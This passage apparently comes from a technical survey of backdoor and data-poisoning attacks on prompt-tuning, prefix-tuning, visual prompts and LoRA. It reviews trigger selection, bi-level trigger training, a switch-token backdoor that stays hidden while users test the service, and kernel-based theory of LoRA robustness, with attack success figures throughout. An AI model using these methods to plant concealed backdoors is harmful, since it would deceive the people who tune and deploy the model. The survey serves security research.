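*BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied a setting that is harder for the attacker, with only 16 training examples per class. With two classes, even two poisoned examples are 6% of the 32 in the training set, and each wrong label noticeably harms performance on the task. Older attacks performed poorly in this setting. Two of them, EP and LWS, had the highest ASRs in the comparison, but their clean accuracy was about 50% on the two-class datasets and 20% on TREC, which has six classes. This is little better than guessing, and a user would have rejected the models at once.

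Cai and colleagues avoid this by choosing triggers that suit the model. Their method looks for words that already push a clean model toward the target label, then discards those whose internal representations are close to those of examples from other classes, since they would confuse the model on clean inputs. A small trained component weighs the remaining candidates separately for each input, on the view that no single trigger works equally well on every sentence.

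They tested the method with RoBERTa-large on five datasets and two prompt methods, P-tuning and DART (a related method that needs no separate network to generate the prompt). Clean accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 92.2% and the ASR from 89.4% to 99.2%. They also removed parts of the selection. Averaged over the ten combinations of dataset and prompt method, the results were:

| Trigger selection | Clean accuracy | ASR |
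|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the candidates | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| The top-ranked candidate for every input | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Choice per input, confusable words kept | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Full method | 88.8% | 95.7% |

Choosing a trigger for each input therefore raised the ASR by about 9 to 13 points and also helped clean accuracy.

However, this method makes the ASR harder to interpret. If a clean model already associates the trigger word with positive reviews, adding it to a negative review may change the prediction without any backdoor. The reported ASR is therefore best read as the combined effect of the trigger word and the backdoor.

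These results are also weak evidence about small modules. Cai and colleagues start from a clean base, but the parameters in their objective include the base's weights as well as the prompt's. P-tuning version 1 also tuned both on SuperGLUE. The attack by Cai and colleagues shows that someone who tunes a prompt-based model on very little data can backdoor it, but not how much of the backdoor is in the prompt.

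Yao, Lou and Qin (2023), in *PoisonPrompt*, did keep the base frozen. They attacked BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B with 5% of the data poisoned, and trained the trigger together with the prompt. This makes the problem bi-level, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another:

min over τ of L_b(p*(τ), τ), where p*(τ) = arg min over p of L_p(p, τ)

The inner problem is to find the prompt that best fits the clean and poisoned training data. The outer problem is to find the trigger that minimizes the backdoor loss L_b with that prompt in place. The target outputs are words that the base model already ranks highly at the answer position, which makes them easier to elicit.

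With soft prompts of 10 to 32 vectors, the attack success rate was between 97.22% and 100% across six datasets. At LLaMA-7B's width of 4,096, that many vectors at the input alone would have 40,960 to 131,072 parameters, at most 0.002% of the model. Accuracy on clean inputs was less than 10 points lower with backdoored prompts than with clean prompts, and the drop was smaller for soft prompts than for hard ones.

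A hard prompt consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary instead of freely trained vectors. Yao and colleagues used four tokens, and the ASR was still above 90% in every setting they tested. Four tokens from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 60 bits, less than two 32-bit numbers. Some of these prompts barely worked on clean inputs. With LLaMA on MNLI, which has three classes, clean accuracy was 46.54% while the ASR was 93.20%.

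So little information can't encode an elaborate rule, and the trained trigger and the frozen base probably produce most of the backdoor's effect. Researchers have long known that an optimised string of words can push an unmodified model towards a chosen answer. Yao and colleagues do not report the ASR of the same triggers with a clean prompt, so it is unclear how much their prompts contribute.

### Measuring success when there is no label

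Generated text has no class label to flip, so Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) had to define attack success differently when they poisoned prefix-tuning for text generation in *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*. They tested summarization with T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, on US Congressional bills and news articles. For text completion, they used GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and Enron emails.

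Their attacker wants the model to write a passage of medical text whenever the trigger appears. From that passage they draw a set T of rare medical terms that hardly occur in the datasets. For a model M and a set of inputs D, their measure is

Target Match(D) = (1/|D|) Σ over x in D of (the share of phrases in T that appear in M(x))

If T has ten phrases and an output contains four of them, that output scores 0.4, and Target Match is the average of these scores. Jiang and colleagues compute it once on triggered inputs, where a high value means a successful attack, and once on clean inputs, where a high value means that the medical text also appears without the trigger. Target Match differs from an ASR because a value of 20% may mean that one output in five contains every phrase, or that every output contains one phrase in five.

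Counting chosen phrases avoids a problem with ROUGE, the score usually used to compare the whole output with the attacker's target. ROUGE measures the overlap in wording between two texts. If the target is the correct summary with "The following news is fake" in front, a clean summary already overlaps heavily with it, so a high ROUGE score is little evidence that the attack worked.

Jiang and colleagues keep ROUGE for checking that summaries of clean inputs are still good. For text completion, they use perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

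In this study the victim runs the tuning, and the attacker only adds examples to the data. It therefore belongs to situation A, but it shows how the length of a prefix affects poisoning. With 5% of the data poisoned and a sentence about Mars as the trigger, Jiang and colleagues varied the length of the prefix from 20 to 80 tokens:

| Dataset | Target Match on triggered inputs, 20 tokens | With a longer prefix |
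|---|---|---|
| Congressional bills | 20% | Close to 100% above 40 tokens |
| Wikipedia | 20% | 80% at 80 tokens |
| Enron emails | 0% | Almost 100% at 80 tokens |

Performance on clean inputs hardly changed. On the bills, the ROUGE score stayed between 0.43 and 0.46, and on Wikipedia the perplexity stayed between 25 and 26. A longer prefix has proportionally more parameters, so its effect resembles that of a higher rank in LoRA. In both cases, a larger module learns the backdoor more readily from the same data.

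The choice of trigger mattered just as much. A single rare string, which works well against classifiers, had almost no effect on the bills and on Wikipedia, and a far smaller effect than the Mars sentence on the other two datasets. With this trigger, the medical terms also appeared at a rate above 10% on clean inputs from the bills once the prefix had more than 40 tokens. Jiang and colleagues argue that a single word is easy to miss in the longer inputs of generation tasks. In support, they made triggers out of repeated rare words and found that the attack worked better as the trigger took up a larger share of the input. Placing the trigger at the start of the text worked best, and placing it in one piece at a random position worked worst.

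An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (2023), reports successful poisoning with as little as 1% of the tuning data, which would be about 190 examples in the bills dataset. Each poisoned example pairs its trigger with a whole passage of the attacker's text, which gives training a much stronger signal than one unchanged label.

### Image prompts and a switchable backdoor

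For image models, a prompt can be a pattern of pixels. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trains a border 30 pixels wide that is added to every 224 × 224 image before a frozen model classifies it. The border covers 23,280 pixels, or 69,840 values across three colour channels. The attacker runs a service that trains prompts on customers' data, and uses the two-part loss above with λ set to 1. The trigger is a small black-and-white patch in the corner of the image.

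They tested four pretrained models on three datasets: CIFAR10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite images). With 5% of the data poisoned and one target class, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.50% in all twelve combinations. The largest fall in clean accuracy was from 72.02% to 68.80%, and most were under one percentage point. Clean prompts have ASRs of 9% to 21% because the ASR includes images that already belong to the target class. With three triggers for three target classes, the ASR stayed above 95% except for one model on EuroSAT, where it was 78.47%.

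The position of the trigger mattered in a way it does not for ordinary backdoors. When Huang and colleagues moved the trigger patch from the border towards the centre of the image, the attack success rate fell from 84.08% at 26 pixels from the border to 17.76% at 54 pixels. Prompts shaped like a stripe or a square patch showed the same pattern.

Increasing λ raised the ASR for distant triggers, but clean accuracy fell substantially. Training the trigger's pattern together with the prompt worked better. On CIFAR10, a small trained trigger at the centre of the image had an ASR of 61.56% with one model and more than 92% with the other three, and clean accuracy fell only slightly.

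These tests also include a control that Yao and colleagues lack, the same trained trigger used with clean prompts. Its ASR was 26.60% and 27.35% on two of the models, well above the roughly 10% that the fixed corner patch reached with clean prompts. A trained trigger can therefore change the output of a model that has no backdoor, though most of the effect here required the poisoned prompt.

The distance effect suggests that a pixel prompt and the trigger work together inside the frozen model, but poorly when they are far apart. Three of the four models are convolutional networks, whose early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Distance affected CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, much less. Huang and colleagues attribute CLIP's generally better results to its higher capacity.

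A prompt can also be added to an image model as extra tokens, as in a language model. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, used such a prompt to build SWARM, a backdoor that the attacker can switch on and off. The victim sends data to a cloud service, which trains the prompt and runs the finished model. The service trains 50 prompt vectors and one extra vector, the switch token, for a frozen vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. At a width of 768, which is usual for a base-size model, the prompt has 38,400 parameters and the switch token has 768.

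When the switch token is absent, the model should classify every image correctly, including those with the trigger. When it is present, the model should still classify clean images correctly but assign triggered ones to the target class. The trigger is faint noise, small enough that people are unlikely to see it. The loss has three terms:

ℓ = ℓ_clean + ℓ_backdoor + λ ℓ_match

The attacker uses the term ℓ_clean to train the 50 prompt vectors and the trigger so that clean and triggered images both get their true labels. With those vectors fixed, the attacker uses ℓ_backdoor to train the switch token and the trigger so that triggered images are classified as the target class and clean images keep their true labels. The last term penalises any change the switch token causes in the model's internal representation of clean images.

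Yang and colleagues averaged the results over 17 image tasks with 800 training images each:

| Condition | Clean accuracy | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 61.48% | Not applicable |
| Switch off | 61.50% | 60.82% classified correctly |
| Switch on | 59.95% | 97.90% sent to the target class |

The backdoor thus depends on a single vector. When Yang and colleagues removed the switch token and trained one prompt for both clean and backdoored behavior, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.36% to 36.64% and the ASR from 96.96% to 66.38%. This is unsurprising because without the switch, the two main terms require different answers for the same triggered image. Dropping the last term left the ASR high but lowered clean accuracy with the switch on to 69.75%. Using more than one switch token brought no improvement.

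A user who tests the service while the switch is off will not detect the backdoor, because it is inactive. This concealment works only if the attacker operates the model after training. If the user downloaded the prompt, the file would either contain the switch token or permanently lack it.

Yang and colleagues also adapted four older image attacks to train only the prompt. The adapted attacks had average ASRs from 58.74% to 96.32%, but they lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points on average. All of these attacks leave the image model clean, unlike BadBone, which poisons the backbone.

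### Why data poisoning alone does worse

An attacker who trains the module controls much more than the training examples, which may explain why these attacks achieve near-perfect results while clean-label poisoning has a low ASR against LoRA.

| Study | What the attacker trains | Poisoned inputs | Trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 20 vectors | 10%, relabelled | Fixed | 99.2–100% |
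| Cai and colleagues | Prompt and base | 6–31%, relabelled | Chosen per input | 89.4–99.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4 tokens, or 10–32 vectors | 5%, new target words | Trained | 90.0–100% |
| Huang and colleagues | 69,840 pixel values | 5%, relabelled | Fixed | 99.5–100% |
| Yang and colleagues | 51 vectors | A triggered copy of every image | Trained | 97.9% on average |

These experiments show that the module can hold both the task and the backdoor. For example, if a prompt of 20 vectors has an ASR of 100% and normal clean accuracy, then 20 vectors are enough. An attacker who trains the prompt can try several triggers and learning rates, measure the ASR of each result and publish only the best one. An attacker who only poisons a dataset gets a single training run, with settings the user chose for the task, and can't correct it if the backdoor fails to form.

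Du and colleagues also tested what happens as the attacker's share of the data shrinks. On SST-2, with about 60,600 training examples, they reduced the poisoned share and compared prompts of 20 and 50 vectors:

| Poisoned share (approximate number) | BERT, 20 / 50 vectors | RoBERTa, 20 / 50 vectors | T5, 20 / 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (61) | 16.9% / 18.2% | 12.8% / 11.2% | 11.4% / 15.7% |
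| 0.2% (121) | 55.8% / 71.7% | 11.4% / 81.5% | 71.9% / 93.1% |
| 0.3% (182) | 86.4% / 86.4% | 21.3% / 69.6% | 99.2% / 98.1% |

The attack barely worked with 61 poisoned examples, given that clean prompts on this dataset already have ASRs of 6.5% to 10.5%. It worked well again at 0.5%, or about 300 examples. The 20-vector prompt could hold the backdoor, as it did when 10% of the data was poisoned, so with 61 examples training failed to find a solution that exists, as happened with LoRA. The longer prompt had a higher ASR in six of the nine comparisons, as with higher LoRA ranks and longer prefixes. RoBERTa's ASR with 50 vectors fell from 81.5% to 69.6% as the amount of poison increased, so single runs are as unreliable here as they were near the threshold in Lelle's experiments.

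Labels account for another part of the difference. With prompt-tuning on SST-2, Zhao and colleagues' clean-label attack did much worse than Du and colleagues' attack, which changed labels and needed far fewer poisoned examples. The comparison is rough because the studies used different base models, triggers and learning rates, but it agrees with the direct test of relabelling under LoRA.

An attacker who only supplies data can still succeed under the right conditions. Jiang and colleagues gave their attacker no control over the tuning, yet a long enough prefix learned the attack almost perfectly on two datasets. A user who tunes a large module on data with attacker-written outputs unintentionally creates many of the conditions that a malicious prompt-trainer would choose.

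An attacker who trains the prompt must also guess what the victim will use it for. When Du and colleagues applied prompts to a dataset from a different domain, the trigger still worked, with ASRs between 83.2% and 100%, but clean accuracy was between 18.1% and 70.3%, too low for most users to keep the prompt. On a different sentiment dataset, accuracy was higher, at 67.9% to 86.6%, but the ASR varied from 31.1% with RoBERTa to 97.6% with T5. An attacker who poisons the user's own data does not have to guess, because the module learns the task that the user wants.

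## Theory of why low-rank tuning may learn a trigger less readily

A small module can hold a backdoor, but LoRA often learned one poorly from poisoned data. For example, BadNet's attack success rate on SST-2 was 15.51%. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to derive this resistance from the low-rank structure itself. They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training examples only to make the model less accurate.

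### Robustness as a difference between two updates

Suppose a model trains on a clean dataset D while an identical copy trains on a poisoned version, D̃. At each step, training changes the parameters by ΔΘ in the first run and by ΔΘ̃ in the second. Liang and colleagues measure how much the poison matters by

M = E ‖ΔΘ − ΔΘ̃‖∞

where E averages over training steps and over pairs of datasets, and the norm picks out the largest difference in any single parameter. A small M means that the poison hardly changes the course of training, so the tuning method is robust. The theory has to establish whether M is larger for full fine-tuning or for LoRA.

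That is hard to do directly because each update depends on all the earlier ones, and because the two methods train different parameters, so the largest entry is taken over different sets of numbers. Liang and colleagues therefore assume that the poisoned inputs differ from the clean ones by a limited amount, and replace M with the average of K(x, x̃), where x is a clean input, x̃ is its poisoned version and K is the neural tangent kernel.

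### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this function to describe how a network's outputs change as it trains. Take a network with a single output f(x). For a given input x, the gradient g(x) lists how much the output would move if each parameter moved slightly. Training on one example xᵢ by gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηχg(xᵢ), where η is the learning rate and χ measures how the loss changes with the output. To a first approximation, the output on another input x then changes by

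−ηχ g(x)·g(xᵢ) = −ηχ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K(x, xᵢ) is therefore the dot product of two gradients, and it measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. If f is a weighted sum of the input's entries, the gradient is the input itself. With x = (1, 0) and a triggered version x̃ = (1, 1), K(x, x̃) is 1 and K(x̃, x̃) is 2, so a training step on the triggered input moves the output for that input twice as far as it moves the output for the clean one.

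In a real network the gradients change during training, so the kernel changes too. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a randomly initialised network stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, which reduces training to a linear problem. With a squared-error loss, the network's error then splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the kernel, and the component with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. Components with small eigenvalues are learned slowly, and only those with an eigenvalue of zero are never learned.

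### What LoRA does to the kernel

Consider one layer, and let u be the vector that enters it when the model reads x, and u′ the vector for x′. Under full fine-tuning, the gradient of one of the layer's outputs with respect to its row of weights is u, so the layer contributes u·u′ to the kernel. Under LoRA, B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero as well. Only B learns at first, and it receives the input through A, so its gradient is Au. The layer's contribution becomes

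K_LoRA(x, x′) = uᵀAᵀA u′ = K_full(x, x′) + uᵀ(AᵀA − I) u′

where I is the identity matrix. The whole difference between the two methods is in the matrix AᵀA − I. Liang and colleagues prove that it is negative semi-definite, meaning that none of its eigenvalues is positive, when the rank is no larger than the layer's width n and the entries of A have a variance below 1/n. The standard implementation uses 1/(3n), which meets the condition.

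The table below gives the eigenvalues for a layer of width 768 and a module of rank 8. The last row uses α = 16, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Common LoRA software multiplies BA by α/r, which is 2 here, so the kernel grows by a factor of 2² = 4.

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| I (full fine-tuning) | 768 equal to 1 | 768 |
| AᵀA (LoRA) | 8 near 1/3, 760 equal to 0 | About 2.7 |
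| AᵀA − I | 8 near −2/3, 760 equal to −1 | About −765 |
| 4AᵀA (LoRA with α = 16) | 8 near 4/3, 760 equal to 0 | About 10.7 |

LoRA keeps about 0.35% of the sum in the first row, or 1.4% with the scaling factor. Liang and colleagues state in their theorem that AᵀA − I has eight eigenvalues equal to the variance times the width, which is 1/3, and 760 equal to zero. Their proof shows that these are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and AᵀA − I could not be negative semi-definite if it had positive eigenvalues. The error does not affect the conclusion for the unscaled update.

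The scaling factor matters more. With α = 16, the eight nonzero eigenvalues of 4AᵀA exceed 1, so 4AᵀA − I is no longer negative semi-definite. In those eight directions, LoRA would learn about a third faster than full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. LoRA still learns much more slowly on average, because an arbitrary vector lies mostly in the other 760 directions.

### From the kernel to information bits

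K(x, x̃) still depends on the dataset and the trigger. To remove that dependence, Liang and colleagues use the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the model responds to small changes, built from the kernel of each input with itself. They summarise its eigenvalues λ in two numbers. The first, the information bits, is half the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The second, the Rényi entropy, log(Σλ^α)/(1 − α), describes how widely the eigenvalues are spread. Here α is the order of the entropy, not LoRA's scaling setting.

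According to the theory, LoRA has fewer information bits and lower entropy. Liang and colleagues interpret fewer information bits as a smaller space in which to fit a backdoor, which makes the model more robust to backdoors. They interpret lower entropy as a smoother, simpler geometry that leaves the model less able to fit clean and corrupted examples together, and so more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

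The inequality for information bits does not follow from the kernel result alone, because eigenvalues below 1 have negative logarithms and the definition leaves out zero eigenvalues. Suppose full fine-tuning gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0.1, and LoRA reduces them to 1 and 0. With natural logarithms, the measure is then −0.80 for full fine-tuning and 0 for LoRA, although LoRA's kernel is smaller in every direction. The inequality would hold for a plain sum of the eigenvalues, but with logarithms it needs a further condition on their size.

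The argument also depends more on interpretation than on mathematics. Neither number depends on the trigger, and a reduction in both is interpreted as protection against one attack and as weakness against another. In contrast, the original measure M applies to any poisoned dataset, so a method with a lower M should also be more robust to untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, which suggests that M does not capture what makes an attack succeed.

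### Reading a large kernel value as weakness

The replacement of M by K(x, x̃) has a problem of its own. Two inputs with a large kernel value have similar gradients, and one might expect similar gradients to produce similar updates, not different ones. Which is right depends on the labels. Take a two-class task with the usual logistic loss, a model that is undecided at the start, and ordinary Euclidean distance in place of the largest entry. The squared difference between the clean and the poisoned update is then

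(η²/4) [K(x, x) + K(x̃, x̃) ± 2K(x, x̃)]

with a plus sign if the attacker changed the label and a minus sign if the label stayed the same. With changed labels, a larger K(x, x̃) does mean a larger disturbance, as Liang and colleagues assume. With clean-label poisoning it means a smaller one. The striking results against LoRA on OPT came from clean-label attacks, where this stand-in for M points the wrong way.

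The comparison between the tuning methods may still hold despite this objection. If A shrinks all the dot products between the vectors entering the layer, all three terms shrink, whichever sign applies. A model that learns a backdoor must respond differently to x and x̃, and at this layer it can do so only through the difference between their vectors. In LoRA, A first projects that difference onto eight directions, which is a more direct reason for LoRA to learn triggers slowly. But A has the same shrinking effect on the vectors that carry the task.

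### Slower for the trigger, or slower for everything?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, analysed the same kind of projection and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They showed that LoRA with a large enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged for the examples in a dataset, so it should train much as full fine-tuning does. Their argument rests on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, under which random projections approximately preserve the dot products between a limited number of vectors.

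The two results are compatible. A matrix AᵀA of rank 8 cannot be close to a 768-dimensional identity matrix, but it may act on a few thousand particular vectors nearly as the identity would, apart from a common scale. With the default variance, that scale is the 0.35% calculated above. As long as the kernel stays constant, a common scale does not change what the model eventually learns, because a higher learning rate or longer training compensates for it exactly.

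The rank determines how evenly the projection shrinks different vectors. For a Gaussian A of rank 8, the squared length of a given vector after projection falls between 0.34 and 1.94 times its average in 90% of random draws. At rank 32, the range narrows to between 0.63 and 1.44. A particular trigger may therefore be harder or easier to learn than the task, depending on the starting values of A, but the projection does not systematically treat triggers differently. Differences between layers should partly average out.

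Even if LoRA slows all learning equally, the model can learn the task and miss the trigger. Suppose that λt is 500 for the task and 5 for the trigger when full fine-tuning ends, which leaves a remaining error of practically zero for the task and 0.7% for the trigger. If LoRA makes learning 100 times slower, the remaining error is 0.7% for the task and 95% for the trigger, so clean accuracy would look normal and the ASR would be low. Training 100 times longer would restore the backdoor. These numbers are only illustrative, but a link that a minority of examples support is likely to have a smaller eigenvalue than the task, so the same pattern could arise without any special resistance to triggers. Moderate fitting uses the same idea, and Jacot and colleagues likewise saw the unequal speeds as a theoretical motive for stopping training early.

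Liang and colleagues trained low-rank LoRA at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and full fine-tuning at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Under plain gradient descent, a tenfold rate applied to 1.4% of the kernel gives about 14% of the speed of full fine-tuning, so LoRA would need a rate around 72 times that of full fine-tuning to match it. However, the squared size of the parameter updates grows with the square of the learning rate, so at these rates LoRA's would average about 1.4 times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA could then score as more sensitive on a measure like M, which compares parameters, even while its outputs changed more slowly.

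Practitioners commonly use a learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that validation accuracy on a clean prompt-safety classification task peaked at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. The ratio was larger in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), with a median of about 33 across matched runs on Qwen and Llama models. In those runs, LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons. These studies used no backdoors, but they suggest that users who tune the learning rate for their task will also remove part of the slow learning that, in theory, protects against backdoors.

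### How far real tuning follows the kernel

All of this assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights in a network of finite width. Liang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing Malladi and colleagues, whose evidence comes from a narrower setting. They tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each task as a sentence in which the model fills in a missing word.

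Malladi and colleagues found kernel behaviour consistently on 8 of the 14 tasks. They counted a task as approximately linear if the linear model recovered at least half of the improvement from real tuning, which is a generous threshold. Question-type classification and several tasks on whether one sentence follows from another did not meet it. On some tasks, a kernel classifier trailed real tuning by up to 16 points with an ordinary classification layer but by only 3 with a prompt.

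The optimiser matters too. Most practitioners use Adam, which early in training moves every parameter by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for this case that uses the signs of the gradients. Under this kernel, when B's gradients shrink with A's starting variance σ², the output changes in proportion to σ rather than σ², so the theory's formula overstates the effect of small initial values. A high learning rate also makes the approximation less reliable because it takes training further from the starting point. On AG's News, the kernel could solve the task, but tuning at the best learning rate did not follow it.

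LoRA can also depart from the theory because A begins to learn once B is no longer zero, and can then turn its eight directions towards whatever reduces the loss, including a trigger. The 760 zero eigenvalues therefore describe only the start of training.

The assumption that one layer differs while the layers below it are identical is less damaging. In Jacot and colleagues' formula, a layer's kernel combines what that layer learns with what the earlier layers learn. If LoRA shrinks every layer's contribution, the total also shrinks, so LoRA's kernel is still smaller than full fine-tuning's. The reduction may be larger in a Transformer than the formula suggests, because users often freeze whole matrices without attaching a LoRA module, and those matrices contribute nothing to the kernel.

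### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues found experimentally that LoRA was more robust than full fine-tuning against backdoors and less robust against untargeted poisoning, in agreement with the theory's two main conclusions. This contrast counts against the simplest version of the slow-learning explanation, since a model that learns everything slowly might also be expected to learn fewer corrupted labels. Slow learning could still hurt under untargeted poisoning if the module has too little time to learn the correct pattern from the remaining clean data.

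LoRA's advantage against backdoors did not make it safe. When Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the data for generative models, LoRA's ASR was still between 84.85% and 88.89%, high enough to be useful to an attacker however full fine-tuning performs under the same conditions. The result also shows that a rank-8 update does not prevent a backdoor when the poison is strong enough, which fits the distillation experiments on OPT better than it fits an explanation based on limited capacity.

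The theory explains the effect of initial variance less well. According to the formula, a larger variance should bring LoRA's kernel closer to that of full fine-tuning, and robustness should change steadily with it. Liang and colleagues saw no obvious relationship under untargeted poisoning, and they acknowledge that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the kernel regime. *LoRA Security* (Liang, 2026), an informal summary, describes the effect of the variance as non-monotonic.

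Liang also writes there that backdoors are "inherently high-rank signals" and that the low-rank constraint weakens them. The paper's theorems do not establish this, and there are good reasons to doubt it. If a trigger adds roughly the same vector to a layer's input every time, a rank-one update can detect that vector and push the output towards the target label. Soft prompts in which one trained vector carried a working backdoor also suggest that a simple trigger needs very little capacity. A style or syntactic trigger may need more, but the theory does not distinguish between types of trigger.

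The evidence on rank is more favourable to the theory, and it doesn't come only from Lelle's experiments. Tran and colleagues tested ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on one of their code models and found a higher ASR at higher ranks, which they attribute to a closer approximation of full fine-tuning. The kernel formula gives the same trend if α/r stays fixed, because the average kernel then grows in proportion to the rank. If α stays fixed, the scaling factor α/r falls as the rank rises, and the average kernel would shrink under plain gradient descent. Rank experiments are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report α.

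Liang and colleagues advise users to keep the rank as low as possible to defend against backdoors. Lelle's rank-8 modules suggest that this may reduce performance only slightly on an easy task. But if the model does learn a backdoor, a lower rank may make it last longer. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) reports experiments on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and some of them may be attackers. When the attackers planted the backdoor as effectively as possible, it survived longer after the attack ended if the LoRA rank was lower. According to the spectral analysis in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), however, rank may not be the main reason that backdoors persist under LoRA.

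## Clean tuning of a base poisoned for a known task

In situation B, the user tunes an already poisoned base on clean data. An attacker who can guess the user's task can make the backdoor task-specific by tying the trigger to one of the task's labels. In their defence study, Zhao and colleagues tested how well such backdoors survive by poisoning several base models and then tuning each one on clean data in up to five ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA, prompt-tuning and both versions of P-tuning.

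To plant the backdoors, they fully fine-tuned each base on a dataset with 800 to 1,500 clean-label poisoned examples. The triggers were a rare string, a fixed sentence about watching a film and a syntactic structure. Every backdoor had an ASR above 95% before the clean tuning, so any drop afterwards reflects how much of the backdoor the tuning removed or masked.

### What the attacker knows

Zhao and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One has the user's own training set, for example because the user outsourced the training. The other knows only the task and poisons the base with a proxy dataset that resembles the user's. The proxy attacker is more realistic for a model in a public repository, since the uploader rarely sees the data that strangers will tune it on. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, had already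 assumed access to either the original dataset or a proxy.

The proxy for SST-2 was IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. For CR it was MR, a set of short film reviews. For CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, it was SST-2. The last pair is an odd choice because one dataset is about grammar and the other about sentiment, and they share little except having two labels.

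The table gives the ASR on SST-2 after clean tuning, for bases poisoned with IMDB:

| Base | Trigger | Full | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare string | 77.63% | 99.70% | 98.78% | 99.30% | 98.31% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 99.78% | 99.26% | 95.85% |
| BERT | Syntax | 67.88% | 79.32% | 91.32% | 88.03% | 80.78% |
| RoBERTa | Rare string | 13.75% | 99.74% | 100% | 99.96% | 43.78% |
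| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 97.76% | 98.64% | 66.30% |
| RoBERTa | Syntax | 58.45% | 71.10% | 80.60% | 72.71% | 66.41% |
| LLaMA | Rare string | 33.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | No result |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 100% | 100% | No result |
| LLaMA | Syntax | 47.19% | 70.85% | 95.05% | 87.02% | No result |

Full fine-tuning had the lowest ASR in every row of the table. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, ASR was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after each of the three PEFT methods. Underfitting does not explain why the backdoor survived PEFT, because the modules learned the task. With the rare-string trigger, LoRA's clean accuracy was 92.00% on BERT and 95.94% on LLaMA, compared with 93.06% and 92.20% for full fine-tuning.

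The pattern also holds on CR and CoLA, and when the attacker has the user's own data. Three bases, three triggers, three datasets and two levels of attacker knowledge give 54 comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA left a higher ASR in 43 and a lower ASR in one. In the other ten, both methods left the ASR at 100%.

### Where the pattern weakens

Full fine-tuning often removed only part of the backdoor. BERT still assigned the target label to more than two thirds of triggered inputs, whichever trigger the attacker used. Results also varied greatly between similar models. When Zhao and colleagues tested the rare string on two more 7-billion-parameter models, the ASR after full fine-tuning was 32.78% on MPT but 98.57% on Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA.

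P-tuning v2 is the exception among the PEFT methods, with an average ASR on RoBERTa of 58.83% over the three triggers, compared with 90.43% for P-tuning v1. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of trainable parameters. On BERT the two versions differed much less (91.65% against 95.53%).

A rough parameter count makes the explanation less certain. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so five prompt positions, with the usual two vectors per position in each layer, come to 245,760 parameters. A rank-8 LoRA module on two matrices per layer, a common default, has 786,432, yet LoRA's average ASR on RoBERTa was 85.98%. P-tuning v2 could still have trained more parameters than LoRA if a helper network generated its vectors. Such a network would have more than six million weights at a hidden size of 128, the largest that Zhao and colleagues list, but they don't specify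 which prompt methods used one.

On SST-2, syntactic triggers survived PEFT less well than the rare-string and sentence triggers. After LoRA, their ASR was 71% to 79%, compared with 87% to 100% for the other two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that similar syntax already occurs in the clean training data. If so, some clean examples pair the trigger with the non-target label, and training on them weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.

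Two other results complicate this explanation. Under full fine-tuning on RoBERTa and LLaMA, the syntactic trigger survived better than the others. On RoBERTa, its ASR was 58.45%, against 13.75% for the rare string, though part of the 58.45% may come from the trigger damaging the sentence. On CR, the syntactic trigger survived LoRA about as well as the others, with an ASR between 94% and 97%. IMDB reviews have several sentences and SST-2 examples have one, so a syntactic pattern learned on IMDB may transfer poorly to SST-2. MR and CR examples are closer in length.

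### The same data or a proxy

Averaging the ASR over the three bases and three triggers shows how much the attacker gains from the user's own data:

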